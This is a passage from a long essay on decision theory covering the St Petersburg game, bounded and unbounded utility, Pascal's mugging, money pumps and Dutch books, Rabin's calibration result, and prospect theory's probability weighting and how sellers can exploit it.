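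There is much less evidence about more speculative programmes. ACX Grants, which the blogger Scott Alexander runs, gave away about $3 million in two rounds, in 2021 and 2024. In a review quoted in *Mo Putera's Quick takes*, Alexander explains why he found it hard to say whether the money was well spent. Many of the projects produced something vague, such as a white paper that might guide later action, or only an intermediate result, such as a new regulation that would matter only if it prevented a disaster. For grants like these, even a review several years later may leave the error nearly as large as the estimate, so the donor must rely mostly on his prior.

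## The St Petersburg game: utility that grows more slowly than money

In the St Petersburg game, a dealer tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. He pays $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second and $8 on the third, and the prize keeps doubling for as long as the coin lands tails. Because the coin is fair, a player has little reason to doubt the odds, as they might with a mugger's offer or a charity's estimate.

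The first prize adds ½ × $2, or $1, to the expected value of a ticket. The second adds ¼ × $4, also $1, and every later prize adds another $1. The expected value is therefore infinite, so an agent that maximizes expected money should pay all it owns for one ticket. Yet half of all players win $2, and three quarters win $4 or less.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, Nicolaus Bernoulli posed a version of the game with a die in a 1713 letter. The game takes its name from the journal of the St Petersburg academy, where his cousin Daniel published a solution in 1738.

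No real dealer could pay every prize. A dealer with $1,048,576 can cover the first 20 prizes, and if he hands over everything he has after a longer run of tails, a ticket is worth only $21. But an agent can't refuse to play for this reason unless it is certain that the dealer's funds are limited. If it gives him even one chance in a quadrillion of being able to pay any prize, the expected value is infinite again. The agent can avoid this if its trust in the dealer falls as the prize grows. Even a sublinear credence penalty is enough here, because the chance of winning a prize already halves each time the prize doubles.

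### Bernoulli's price

In 1728 the mathematician Gabriel Cramer suggested two ways to get a finite price, both of which change how much the prizes count. The first was to put a ceiling on their value, because he said twenty million coins would give him no more pleasure than ten million. If every prize above $10 million counts as $10 million, a ticket is worth about $24, and doubling the ceiling adds only $1.

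His second suggestion was that utility grows as the square root of money. In his version of the game the prizes were 1, 2, 4, 8 coins and so on, which gives an expected utility of about 1.71, the utility of 2.9 coins. (The encyclopedia gives 2.9 as the utility itself.) The dollar prizes above are twice as large, so the ticket is worth $5.83.

Daniel Bernoulli used the logarithm of the player's total wealth, so that a 1% gain adds the same utility for a pauper as for a rich man. His paper appeared in English as *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli, 1954). For a player with wealth W, the highest acceptable price c is the one that leaves expected utility unchanged:

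ln W = ½·ln(W − c + 2) + ¼·ln(W − c + 4) + ⅛·ln(W − c + 8) + …

With W = $1,000, the two sides are equal at c = $10.95. At that price, the three smallest prizes leave the player poorer and together lower her expected utility by 0.0066, while the larger prizes raise it by the same amount. The prize for a first head on the 30th toss, about a billion dollars, adds a dollar to the expected payout but only about a thousandth of a cent in her calculation.

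A millionaire should pay up to $20.88, which is less than $10 more than someone with a thousandth of the wealth should pay. Real people might pay these prices, but under prospect theory, which gives small chances extra weight, the price can become infinite again.

### Prizes that outrun the curve

In 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger pointed out that the dealer can raise the prizes. If he pays e^(2^n) dollars for a first head on toss n, the logarithms of the prizes are 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the expected utility is infinite. The first three prizes are $7.39, $54.60 and $2,981, and the fifth is already about $79 trillion. Prizes of 4^n dollars are enough if utility is the square root of money. This works for any utility function without an upper limit, because a large enough prize can reach any level of utility.

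A mugger can do the same. Suppose he asks the player with $1,000 for $20, and she thinks the chance that he will keep his promise is one in a quadrillion, however much he promises. Losing $20 would lower her logarithmic utility by about 0.02 units, so he has to promise a sum with nearly nine trillion digits. An agent with linear utility would pay for a promised sum with 17 digits. The logarithmic agent requires a far larger promise, but the mugger can still make it in one word, because a googolplex has more than enough digits. If utility has a ceiling, and reaching it would add less than a quadrillion times the utility she would lose with the $20, no promise works.

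The logarithm also has no lower bound and goes to minus infinity as wealth falls to zero. For Bernoulli's player, any chance of losing everything, however tiny, therefore outweighs every possible gain. A mugger could get 99% of her wealth by threatening to ruin her. To be safe from threats as well as promises, she needs a utility function bounded both above and below.

The economist Kenneth Arrow concluded that a rational agent's utility must be bounded. One argument for this uses the continuity axiom, a standard assumption of expected utility theory. It requires that if an agent ranks B between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be $1, B be $2, and C be a St Petersburg ticket whose prizes are in units of utility. A gamble with any chance of the ticket is better than $2, and a gamble with no chance of it is just $1, so no gamble is exactly as good as $2. An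 agent with unbounded utility therefore violates the axiom. Defenders of unbounded utility can reply that this is a reason to drop the axiom, since some things may be worth any risk of ending up with $1 instead of $2.

### Lives don't lose value as they add up

Bernoulli's argument is about one person's money. A second million changes a life less than the first did, but the thousandth person rescued from a flood gains as much as the first. An agent that cares about other people equally therefore has a reason to count lives linearly. Ord (2025) observes in *Evaluating the Infinite* that someone whose utility has a ceiling can't hold that an extra happy life adds the same value however many others there are. If she learned that distant galaxies were full of happy people, she would have to care less about creating a happy life here.

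Unbounded utility isn't obviously incoherent for selfish agents either. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, imagine a Methuselah who would give up a sure dollar for any nonzero chance of extra life, provided the number of extra years was large enough. His utility has no ceiling, yet it is hard to say what is wrong with him. The feeling that something must be wrong may be weak evidence. Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, distrust intuitions about huge stakes because people are so bad at judging them. In one experiment, people would pay about the same to save 2,000 birds as to save 20,000.

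Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)* (2022) illustrates a drawback of linear utility. Bankman-Fried, who then ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, felt "very strongly" that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare. The economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would take a 51% chance of doubling the Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and whether he would keep playing. Bankman-Fried agreed with one caveat, that the two Earths be in separate universes, since otherwise people from the first might have settled the second anyway. Cowen objected that repeated play leads to nonexistence. Bankman-Fried replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

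Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 0.51 × 2, or 1.02.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if so | Expected Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 0.12% (1 in 840) | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 100 | 6 in 10^30 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7.2 |

After ten rounds the expected value has risen by 22%, and the Earth is gone in 839 cases out of 840. Under linear utility it is never better to stop, because one more round always adds 2% to the expected value, but if play never stops, everything disappears with probability one. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* discusses choices of this kind, where each step looks like an improvement but the limit is far worse than any of the steps.

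An agent whose utility function is only slightly curved will refuse Cowen's offer. With u(x) = x^b, the agent declines if b is below 0.971. But an agent with b = 1/2 finds a 51% chance of four Earths exactly as attractive as a linear agent finds a 51% chance of two, so it would accept if Cowen offered to quadruple the Earth instead of doubling it.

### Paying to swap tickets

An agent with unbounded utility can also lose money to a dealer who hides nothing. Suppose its utility is linear in money and its St Petersburg ticket pays $16. It values a new ticket above any finite sum, so it gives back the $16 and pays a fee to get one. The new ticket pays $4, and the agent swaps again. It would do this whatever the prize, and each swap leaves it with the same kind of ticket it started with and less money.

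Russell and Isaacs give a version in which a single offer is certain to cost the agent money, even though the agent never swaps tickets. Lin, who values money linearly, holds ticket A. Somebody across town offers her $100 plus ticket B, which is for a different coin, in exchange for ticket A. The taxi costs only $50, so she goes. When she arrives, she learns that B has paid $16. As far as she knows, her own coin is still untossed, and she values A at more than $116. She therefore keeps A, as she would have whatever B had paid, and goes home $50 poorer.

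Lin can lose money even if she looks ahead. In another version, a visitor will come to her house unless she pays him $50 to stay away. If he comes, he will tell her what A has paid and offer to swap it for B if she adds $100. She foresees that she would accept, because B will look better than any prize A could have paid. Accepting would leave her $100 down, so she pays the $50, even though she could have let him in, kept A and lost nothing.

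Foresight protects an expected utility maximizer from the dean and his contracts, but it fails here because the ticket is better than every prize it can pay. If Lin learns the result of either A or B, she prefers the other one. This never happens to an agent with bounded utility, who values some of the prizes more than the ticket.

Russell and Isaacs trace the trouble to an endless series of prospects, each at least twice as good as the one before. They don't conclude that utility must have a ceiling in the ordinary sense. Their example of an agent who faces no such series is Maggie, who can stay at home, go to the park or go to the aquarium. She finds the aquarium infinitely better than the park, so no ordinary utility function can represent her preferences, but Lin's problem doesn't arise for her. She would still be very easy to mug, because she'd give up a certain trip to the park for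 a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of going to the aquarium.

### An endless list of good bets

In 1999, the philosopher Vann McGee described another way to exploit unbounded utility, which he called an "airtight Dutch book". Arntzenius and colleagues present it as a series of bets on a fair coin, which a bookmaker tosses until it lands tails. The table shows the first four bets.

| First tails on toss | Chance | Bet 1 | Bet 2 | Bet 3 | Bet 4 | All bets together |
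|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | +$3 | −$4 | | | −$1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | | +$9 | −$10 | | −$1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | | | +$21 | −$22 | −$1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | | | | +$45 | −$1 (bet 5 loses $46) |

Bet 1 also loses $1 if the coin never lands tails, which has probability zero. The bets have expected values of $1.50, 25 cents, 12.5 cents, 6.25 cents and so on, so an agent with linear utility wants every one of them. The expected values add up to $2. But each win is $1 smaller than the loss on the next bet, and an agent that takes all the bets loses $1 however the coin lands.

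The bookmaker needs an endless list of bets, because an agent that takes only the first four loses $1 with probability 7/8, wins $45 with probability 1/16 and otherwise breaks even, for an average gain of $1.94. The stakes also have to grow without limit, so they would eventually reach any ceiling on utility. They needn't be in dollars, and *Trust in Bayes* restates the argument for an agent whose utility is unbounded in human lives or in proofs of theorems.

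Arntzenius and colleagues reply that the agent's utility function is fine, but that it has made a mistake about infinite choices. They compare the agent to Eve, whom Satan offers an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She may eat as many as she likes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece gets her more apple, but it doesn't follow that she should take them all. If she has to choose a whole set at once, any finite set is better than all of them, and a larger finite set is better than a smaller one, so there is no best set. Similarly, McGee's victim should take some large finite number of bets.

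They also show that infinite sums can give paradoxical results even when utility is bounded. If friend 1 in an endless line hands $1 to friend 0, friend 2 hands $2 to friend 1, and so on, everyone ends up a dollar richer, although no money has come from outside. A bookmaker could likewise split McGee's bets among infinitely many people who each risk $1. Each of them would get a good bet, even with bounded utility, and the bookmaker would still be certain to profit.

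The reply is weaker when the choices come one at a time. If Eve can't commit herself in advance and believes that taking one piece won't affect her later choices, Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she should take every piece and lose the Garden. They say her choices are rational and blame the loss on her inability to bind herself. Someone playing Cowen's game with linear utility has the same problem. He might plan to stop after ten rounds, but after the tenth he'll want an eleventh.

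Russell and Isaacs answer that neither defence helps Lin in particular. She doesn't face an endless list of ever better options, because she could have stayed at home and no option was clearly better. And if an inability to commit excuses her, it also excuses the academic who swaps her contracts in a circle, and every other agent who loses money through a series of trades. A philosopher could accept that, but would then have to stop treating money pumps as evidence of irrationality in finite cases too, which seems a lot to give up to keep St Petersburg tickets.

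### Infinities of different sizes

Ord removes a different reason for a ceiling. In the standard theory, a St Petersburg ticket, a 50% chance of getting one, and a ticket with doubled prizes all have infinite expected value, so an agent can't rank them. Ord uses the hyperreals, a number system with many infinite numbers that obey the ordinary rules of arithmetic. In his approach, the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … equals ω, and 2 + 2 + 2 + … equals 2ω.

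To value the ticket, Ord adds up the contributions in order of the size of the prize. Among prizes up to N, each power of two contributes 1, so the running total is log₂(N), rounded down. Replacing N with ω gives log₂(ω), rounded down, which is infinite but far smaller than ω. A 50% chance of getting a ticket is then worth half as much as a ticket, as one would hope. But adding up the contributions toss by toss makes the same ticket worth ω. Ord acknowledges that he can't yet fully justify the choice of order, or several other choices in the method.

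These values rank tickets without giving them a fair price. Russell and Isaacs argue that nothing could be worth exactly as much as a ticket, because any finite sum is worth less, and anything worth more than every finite sum is worth more than a ticket that is sure to pay a finite one. The ticket is still better than each of its prizes on Ord's scale, so Lin would lose her $50 here too.

### Genuine offers that a curved utility function refuses

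Curved utility protects an agent from some bad offers but also makes it refuse good ones. A player with logarithmic utility buys the genuine $20 ticket from earlier, with its one-in-a-hundred chance of $10,000, only if she has more than about $760. If the $20 instead buys a one-in-a-million chance of $100 million, which is also worth $100 on average, she needs about $7.5 million. Refusing may be sensible if she'll spend the winnings on herself. But if she would give them to people who each need a small part, she is turning down something worth five times its price.

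In 2000 the economist Matthew Rabin proved that concave utility can't explain ordinary caution without also implying that people would refuse absurdly good bets. Many people would turn down a coin toss that loses them $100 or wins them $110. If someone would do so at every level of wealth, and only because her utility is concave, she would also refuse a toss that might lose her $1,000, however much she could win.

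The proof compares the most she could gain with the least she could lose. Let r be the utility of her last $100.

- She refuses the small bet, so another $110 would add at most r. If she had that $110 she would refuse again, so the next $110 would add no more than the last $100 of the first $110 did. By concavity, that is at most 10/11 of r. Each further $110 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before, so all possible gains together are worth at most r·(1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + …), or 11r.
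- Going down, each loss hurts more than the last. The first $200 costs her at least 2r, and similar reasoning shows that each further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as that bound for the previous $200. A loss of $1,000 therefore costs at least 2r·(1 + 1.1 + 1.21 + 1.331 + 1.4641), or 12.2r.

Since 12.2r is more than 11r, no prize is large enough. Her refusals imply that no fortune counts for more than eleven times as much as her last $100, which is an extremely low ceiling.

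Bernoulli's player avoids this result. She turns down the small bet only if she has less than $1,100, because the logarithm is nearly straight over small changes in wealth. So concave utility doesn't have to lead to Rabin's absurdity, but then it can't explain why people with comfortable incomes refuse to risk $100. Several economists think people refuse because they judge outcomes as gains or losses from what they have now, instead of by their total wealth.

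Whitmeyer (2025), in *Calibrating the Subjective*, shows that Rabin's conclusion also depends on taking the probabilities as given. If an observer doesn't know how likely a person thinks she is to win, the observer can infer much less from her refusal. It implies only that she must also refuse bets with at least as large a loss and no better a ratio of gain to loss. If she refuses to risk $100 to gain $110, she must also refuse to risk $1,000 to gain $1,100, but she could still accept risking $1,000 to gain $2,000. For example, if her utility is linear and she thinks she has a 47% chance of winning, the first bet loses her $1.30 on average and the last gains her $410.

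This is a strange thing to believe about a fair coin. Whitmeyer suggests that people needn't base their decisions on the odds an experimenter tells them, which is true but won't convince everyone. The result matters more for strangers' promises, where no one knows the odds. An agent that refuses a mugger may have a low ceiling on its utility or may think the mugger is lying, and we can't tell which from the refusal alone.

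### Where to put the ceiling

A ceiling can be much higher than the one in Rabin's proof. *Notes on Pascal’s Mugging* considers a limit of 20 billion, in the same units as the $20 that the mugger wants. He then gets nothing unless the agent thinks he has more than one chance in a billion of delivering. In Branwen's formula, an offer above the limit counts as zero, which is odd, because the agent would rather have 20 billion than 20 billion and one. A smoother choice is

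u(x) = x/(x + K),

where K is $20 billion and x is what the agent gains. Small sums count almost linearly, and no sum counts for more than $20 billion would if utility stayed linear. The one-in-a-million chance of $100 million is worth $99.50 to this agent, so it pays the $20. A one-in-a-quadrillion chance of any fortune at all is worth at most a five-hundredth of a cent. In this example any K between $25 million and $20 quadrillion accepts the first offer and refuses the second, so the agent doesn't need to choose very precisely.

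Choosing a limit is harder for an agent that cares about more than its own money. Branwen imagines designing a rational Gandhi whose goal is to reduce all human suffering. The human population may keep growing, so a limit that seems generous today could be too low in a thousand years. A selfish agent's limit could be based on the most pleasure it can feel in a second and the length of its life, but an upgrade to either would make the limit wrong. Muggers can exploit an agent whose limit is too high, while an agent whose limit is too low will lose interest before its work is done. With K set at 20 billion lives, for example, preventing human extinction could never count for more than 20 billion lives, even if it allowed trillions of people to live.

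Branwen also considers an immortal agent that reaches its utility ceiling. Every action would be equally worthless to it, so after a million years of pleasure it might stop moving and starve. He doesn't expect ever to feel that way, which is partly why he rejects the ceiling.

This is a good objection to a utility function that becomes flat, as Cramer's did at ten million coins. It doesn't apply to x/(x + K), which approaches one but never reaches it. An agent with this function always prefers more to less, but it won't keep playing Cowen's game indefinitely. If x and K are measured in Earths, it accepts the 51–49 bet only while it has fewer than K/49 Earths. With K = 100, it plays at one Earth and at two, and stops if it gets to four.

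The agent does lose almost all willingness to take risks as it nears the ceiling. At x = 99K it has 99% of the utility it could ever get, so it would refuse a gamble with a 98% chance of multiplying its wealth by a googolplex and a 2% chance of losing it all.

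## Lottery tickets and insurance: giving small chances extra weight

Many people who insure their homes also buy lottery tickets. A concave utility function explains the insurance but makes the tickets look even worse than their average payout does, and a convex one has the opposite problem. People may make both purchases because they give a small chance of a gain or a loss more weight than its probability.

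*Probability Weighting Functions* (al-Nowaihi and Dhami, 2010) describes an experiment that shows why changing the utility function isn't enough. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% of them took the sure sum. They then divided both chances by four, and 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Dividing both chances by four also divides both expected utilities by four, so an expected utility maximizer who prefers the 3,000 in the first choice must prefer it in the second. Both majority choices make sense if the step from 80% to certainty counts for more than the step from 20% to 25%.

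### Measuring the weights

Kahneman and Tversky built prospect theory around such findings in 1979. Barberis (2012) writes in *Thirty Years of Prospect Theory in Economics* that economists widely regard it as the best description of how people evaluate risk in experiments. The theory describes people's choices without recommending them.

The most widely used measurements come from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). Their subjects were 25 graduate students at Stanford and Berkeley with no particular background in decision theory. Each received a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 5% chance of $100, beside seven sure sums, and the student chose between the gamble and each sum. A second set of seven sums narrowed the range. The midpoint between the lowest sum the student accepted and the highest sum the student rejected gave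 the gamble's cash equivalent, the sure sum the student valued as much as the gamble. Each student priced 28 gambles with gains and 28 with losses.

The median student valued a 5% chance of $100 at $14, almost three times its average payout, but a 50% chance at only $36 and a 95% chance at $78. The median student would pay $8 to avoid a 5% chance of losing $100, but only $84 to avoid a 95% chance. So the students took risks to win when the chance was small and avoided them when it was large, and they did the opposite with losses. Twenty-two of the 25 showed all four tendencies.

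Tversky and Kahneman fitted these formulas to each student's choices:

u(x) = x^0.88 for a gain of x, and −2.25·x^0.88 for a loss of x

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

The numbers are medians across the students. The factor of 2.25 means a loss counts more than twice as much as an equal gain. Students wanted a chance to win about $200 before they would accept an equal chance of losing $100. The table shows the weights.

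| Probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 5% | 0.132 | 0.111 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.945 |

Tversky and Kahneman tested only 25 students, who chose between hypothetical sums, and this is a small basis for a theory that economists apply to whole markets. However, they also describe an experiment by Kachelmeier and Shehata on master's students in Beijing, some of whom earned about three times their normal monthly income in one session. Even these students valued a 5% chance of winning a prize at three times the average payout of that chance.

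### The price of two lottery tickets

Suppose one ticket gives a 1% chance of $100 and another gives a one-in-a-million chance of $1 million. Each pays $1 on average. The cash equivalent c of the first ticket solves c^0.88 = w(0.01) × 100^0.88. Since w(0.01) is 0.055, c is $3.72. For the second ticket, w is 0.000219, or 219 times the probability, and c is about $69.

These prices come from comparing the ticket with a sure gain. Someone who buys the ticket with her own money, and counts the price as a loss if she doesn't win, will pay less because losses count for more than gains. By the same formulas, she would pay up to $1.56 for the first ticket and about $28 for the second, both still far above what the tickets are worth on average.

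The $69 is much less reliable than the $3.72. Tversky and Kahneman call their formula a reasonably good approximation for chances between 5% and 95%, so both prices are extrapolations, but one in a million is much further outside that range than 1%. Another popular formula, from Prelec's *The Probability Weighting Function*, is w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between zero and one. If we choose α so that a 1% chance gets the same weight as in Tversky and Kahneman's formula, the second ticket is worth about $850.

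People may also give a small chance no weight at all. Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 graph of the weights stopped short of both ends because they thought that people either exaggerate very unlikely events or ignore them. Al-Nowaihi and Dhami collect evidence of people ignoring them. For example, before 1985 only 10–20% of American motorists chose to wear seat belts.

Within the range of the measurements, extra weight on small chances makes a person accept some genuine offers that Bernoulli's player refuses. She values the genuine $20 ticket, a 1% chance of $10,000, as much as $372 in cash, and would pay up to $156 of her own money for it. But she would also buy it at $120, although it is worth only $100 on average. At moderate odds, she makes the opposite error and refuses gambles worth taking. The median student would choose a sure $40 over a 50% chance of $100, which is worth $50 on average.

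The weights also make an agent easier for a mugger to exploit. In the power-law model, raising a promise tenfold multiplies its weighted value by 10^(b−ag). Tversky and Kahneman's estimates give b = 0.88 and, because their w(p) is close to p^0.61 for small chances, g = 0.61. With these exponents and a linear credence penalty (a = 1), an agent finds a promise 86% more attractive when the mugger makes it ten times larger. The penalty would have to be steeper than a = 1.44 to stop larger promises from being more attractive.

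### Splitting one prize into many

The simplest way to use the weights is to multiply each outcome's utility by the weight of its probability and add the results. But then a seller can make a gamble more attractive by splitting its prize. Suppose he replaces the 1% chance of $100 with ten separate chances of one in 1,000, each of a slightly different prize just under $100. The new gamble is a little worse than the old one, since the buyer is as likely to win but wins slightly less. But a chance of one in 1,000 has a weight of 0.0145, so the ten chances have a total weight of 0.145, compared with 0.055 for the original 1% chance.

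| Number of prizes, all just under $100 | Chance of each | Cash equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | $3.72 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,000 | about $11 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | about $31 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | about $88 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | about $243 |

In the last row, the buyer values a 1% chance of winning less than $100 at $243. The splitting happens inside a single gamble, so she can't protect herself by keeping a running total of the seller's promises, as the mugger's victim could.

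The opposite happens with large chances. If somebody splits a sure $100 into even chances of $100 and $100.01, the two weights add up to 0.84, and the cash equivalent falls to about $82. In both cases the person prefers a dominated prospect, meaning that the alternative is at least as likely to reach any given sum and more likely to reach some.

No curved weighting function avoids this. Suppose splitting a chance never changes its total weight, so that w(p + q) = w(p) + w(q), and certainty has a weight of 1. If certainty is split into n equal chances, each has a weight of 1/n, and m of them together have a weight of m/n. So w(p) = p for every fraction. Since w never falls as p rises, the weight of any other probability must lie between the weights of the fractions on either side of it. Those fractions can be as close together as we like, so w(p) = p everywhere. A person who weighs each outcome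 separately must therefore use plain probabilities or let a seller raise or lower a gamble's value by splitting it.

Kahneman and Tversky intended their 1979 theory for gambles with at most two prizes. They also assumed that people notice and discard dominated options before weighing the rest. That is plausible for gambles with two or three outcomes, but a buyer could easily overlook a dominated option when comparing lotteries with 10,000 prizes.

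### Weights that depend on rank

In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed a different solution. He applied the weighting function to the chance of doing at least as well as a given outcome, instead of to the chance of that outcome alone. For a gamble that pays X with probability p, Y with probability q, and otherwise Z, where X is the best outcome and Z the worst, the value is

w(p)·u(X) + [w(p + q) − w(p)]·u(Y) + [1 − w(p + q)]·u(Z).

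The weight on Y is the weight of getting Y or better, minus the weight of getting something better than Y. The weights always add up to 1. If the seller splits X into ten near-identical prizes, their weights are w(p/10), then w(2p/10) − w(p/10), and so on up to w(p) − w(9p/10). These add up to w(p), the weight X had before the split, so the seller gains nothing by splitting it.

Tversky and Kahneman adopted this method in 1992, applying it to gains and losses separately, and called the result cumulative prospect theory. Buchak's theory uses the same method as a standard of rational choice. The calculations for single-prize tickets stay the same, because the only prize is also the best.

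Under this formula, people give extra weight to small chances of extreme outcomes, good or bad, and neglect unlikely outcomes in the middle. Bernheim and Sprenger (2019), in *Direct Tests of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, quote a review's warning that economists often misunderstand this. With Tversky and Kahneman's weights for gains, a 1% chance counts as 5.5% if it leads to the best outcome, as 8.8% if it leads to the worst, and as only 0.5% if there is a 50% chance of something better.

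### Do people's weights depend on rank?

The rank-dependent formula solves the theorists' problem, but people may not follow it. Bernheim and Sprenger (2020) tested it with three-outcome gambles in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, a later version of the same study. They raised Y slightly and found how far Z had to fall to leave a subject indifferent between the original gamble and the new one. This fall measures the weight on Y relative to the weight on Z.

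They then repeated the test with a different X. If X moves from below Y to above it, Y becomes the second-best outcome instead of the best, while Z remains the worst and keeps its weight. By Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a 30% chance of Y gets a weight of 0.32 when Y is the best outcome, but 0.16 when a 40% chance of X ranks above it. Subjects should therefore accept a much smaller fall in Z for the same rise in Y.

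For the gambles in the experiment, standard parameters implied that the fall in Z would shrink by 22% to 46%. But it changed by no more than 3% in either direction, and the 95% confidence intervals ruled out any change larger than 7%.

The subjects weighted probabilities nonlinearly, so the lack of a rank effect can't be explained by their using plain probabilities. The average slope of the weighting function was about 19% lower between 0.4 and 0.7 than between 0.7 and 0.9. Subjects might have ignored X because it was the same in both gambles they were comparing, so Bernheim and Sprenger ran a version in which X changed too. They again found no effect of rank.

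If people weigh each outcome separately, sellers should be able to profit by splitting prizes. A third experiment compared gambles that paid a single prize with gambles that divided the chance of winning it equally between a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller one. The split should have made the gamble more valuable under separate weighting, and should have made almost no difference under rank-dependent weighting. But the subjects valued the split gambles noticeably less. Bernheim and Sprenger suggest that people weigh outcomes separately but dislike complicated gambles.

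A dislike of complexity would stop a seller from offering 10,000 near-identical prizes, but it doesn't remove the flaw in separate weighting, because the same mistake can occur between two equally complicated gambles. Suppose the first gives a 0.5% chance of $100 and a 0.5% chance of $99.99, and the second gives a 1% chance of $100 and a 1% chance of one cent. Each has three outcomes, including winning nothing. The second is plainly better, but a person who weighs outcomes separately with Tversky and Kahneman's parameters values the first at $5.23 and the second at $3.72.

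The rank test is strong evidence against cumulative prospect theory at moderate odds. It is much weaker evidence about lottery tickets, because its main comparison depends on the shape of w between 0.4 and 0.9, while the predicted value of a ticket depends on the shape of w near zero. For a ticket with one prize, the two theories give the same price.

### The St Petersburg game with human weights

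Rank-dependent weights don't give the St Petersburg game a finite price. The chance of winning at least 2^n dollars is 2^(−(n−1)), so the weight on that prize is

w(2^(−(n−1))) − w(2^(−n)).

For small chances, w(p) is close to p^g, so this weight is proportional to 2^(−gn). The utility of the prize is 2^(bn). Each prize therefore adds an amount proportional to 2^((b−g)n), and the sum is finite only if b is less than g. Blavatskyy found that most estimates for real people don't meet this condition. With b = 0.88 and g = 0.61, each prize eventually adds about 21% more than the one before.

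Without the weighting, a utility exponent of 0.88 would give the ticket a finite cash equivalent of about $16. The extra weight on small chances removes the protection that curved utility gave. Even if the dealer has only $1,048,576, which makes the ticket worth $21 on average, the formulas give it a cash equivalent of about $330.

The prizes don't have to double. Rieger and Wang pointed out in 2006 that prospects with a finite expected value can have infinite utility in cumulative prospect theory, as Hinnosaar notes in *On the impossibility of protecting risk-takers* (2016). Suppose the dealer multiplies the prize by 1.8 for each tail, starting from $1.80. The average payout is then only $9, but each prize eventually adds about 10% more weighted value than the last, so the player would pay any price for a ticket.

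One repair is to use a weighting function that isn't infinitely steep at zero. If w(p) is never more than, say, 50 times p, then for very small chances the weights shrink as fast as the probabilities, and any b below 1 makes the original game's value finite. We can't tell from people's choices at ordinary odds whether their weights behave this way.

### Selling tickets without limit

A seller can exploit such a buyer with a finite number of prizes. In *Risk-neutral firms can extract unbounded profits from consumers with prospect theory preferences*, Azevedo and Gottlieb (2012) proved that a firm can make its expected profit from a single consumer as large as it likes. Their conditions hold for virtually every version of prospect theory that economists use.

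Tversky and Kahneman's parameters show how this can happen. The seller offers one prize and keeps the average payout at $1, so each time he makes the prize a thousand times larger, he makes the chance of winning a thousand times smaller.

| Chance of winning | Prize | Cash equivalent | Highest price from the buyer's pocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $100 | $3.72 | $1.56 |
| 1 in a million | $1 million | $69 | $28 |
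| 1 in a billion | $1 billion | $577 | $230 |
| 1 in a trillion | $1 trillion | $4,806 | $1,913 |

Multiplying the prize by 1,000 multiplies its utility by 1,000^0.88, while the weight on winning falls only by a factor of 1,000^0.61. The ticket becomes more valuable to the buyer without costing the seller more on average. This happens whenever b is greater than g, the same condition that makes the St Petersburg game's value infinite. Loss aversion lowers the prices by about 60%, but they still rise.

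Azevedo and Gottlieb also show that for any gamble, there is another that both the firm and the consumer prefer. If the seller has been charging $20 for the million-dollar ticket, he can offer the billion-dollar ticket for $100. His expected profit rises from $19 to $99, and the buyer also prefers the new deal. Since a gamble that is better for both always exists, standard models of markets have no equilibrium when consumers have these preferences.

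Hinnosaar extended the result to sellers who can't use lotteries. In his auction, the highest bidder wins the object and usually pays nothing, but has a small chance of owing a very large sum, depending on how close the second-highest bid is. Losing bidders pay nothing, and the seller never pays a buyer. If each further dollar of loss matters less than the last, and eventually hardly at all, the seller can increase the large sum with little effect on the bidders and so raise the expected profit without limit.

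Hinnosaar writes that essentially all versions of prospect theory in the literature meet this condition, but Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters don't. Making the bill ten times larger and ten times less likely makes it feel about 55% worse to their median student, because the exponent on the size of a loss, 0.88, is greater than the 0.69 that governs the weights on losses. So this student would be too frightened to bid, despite overpaying for lottery tickets.

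An agent whose utility has a floor is more exposed, even if it uses plain probabilities. Suppose it values money linearly but treats any loss above $1,000 as a loss of $1,000. The agent would accept a 1% chance of a bill of any size in exchange for an object worth $20, because it counts that risk as a loss of at most $10. If the bill is $1 million, the agent pays $10,000 on average. The floor protects the agent from a mugger's threats, but it also makes the agent ignore how far a loss exceeds the floor.

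### Gamblers who never stop

The buyers in these examples make one purchase each. In *Until the Bitter End*, Ebert and Strack studied a gambler who repeatedly decides whether to continue. She follows cumulative prospect theory and is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee that she will change her plans. They proved that she never stops if she can choose from enough small gambles.

The proof starts with a single bet. Suppose she has a 1% chance of winning $99 and a 99% chance of losing $1, which is a fair bet. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the possible gain has a weighted value of 3.2 and the possible loss 2.1, so she accepts. Ebert and Strack show that if the weighting is strong enough compared with loss aversion, then at every level of wealth she will find some fair long-shot bet attractive, however small the stakes. Because she strictly prefers that bet to not betting, she will also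 accept a slightly unfair version.

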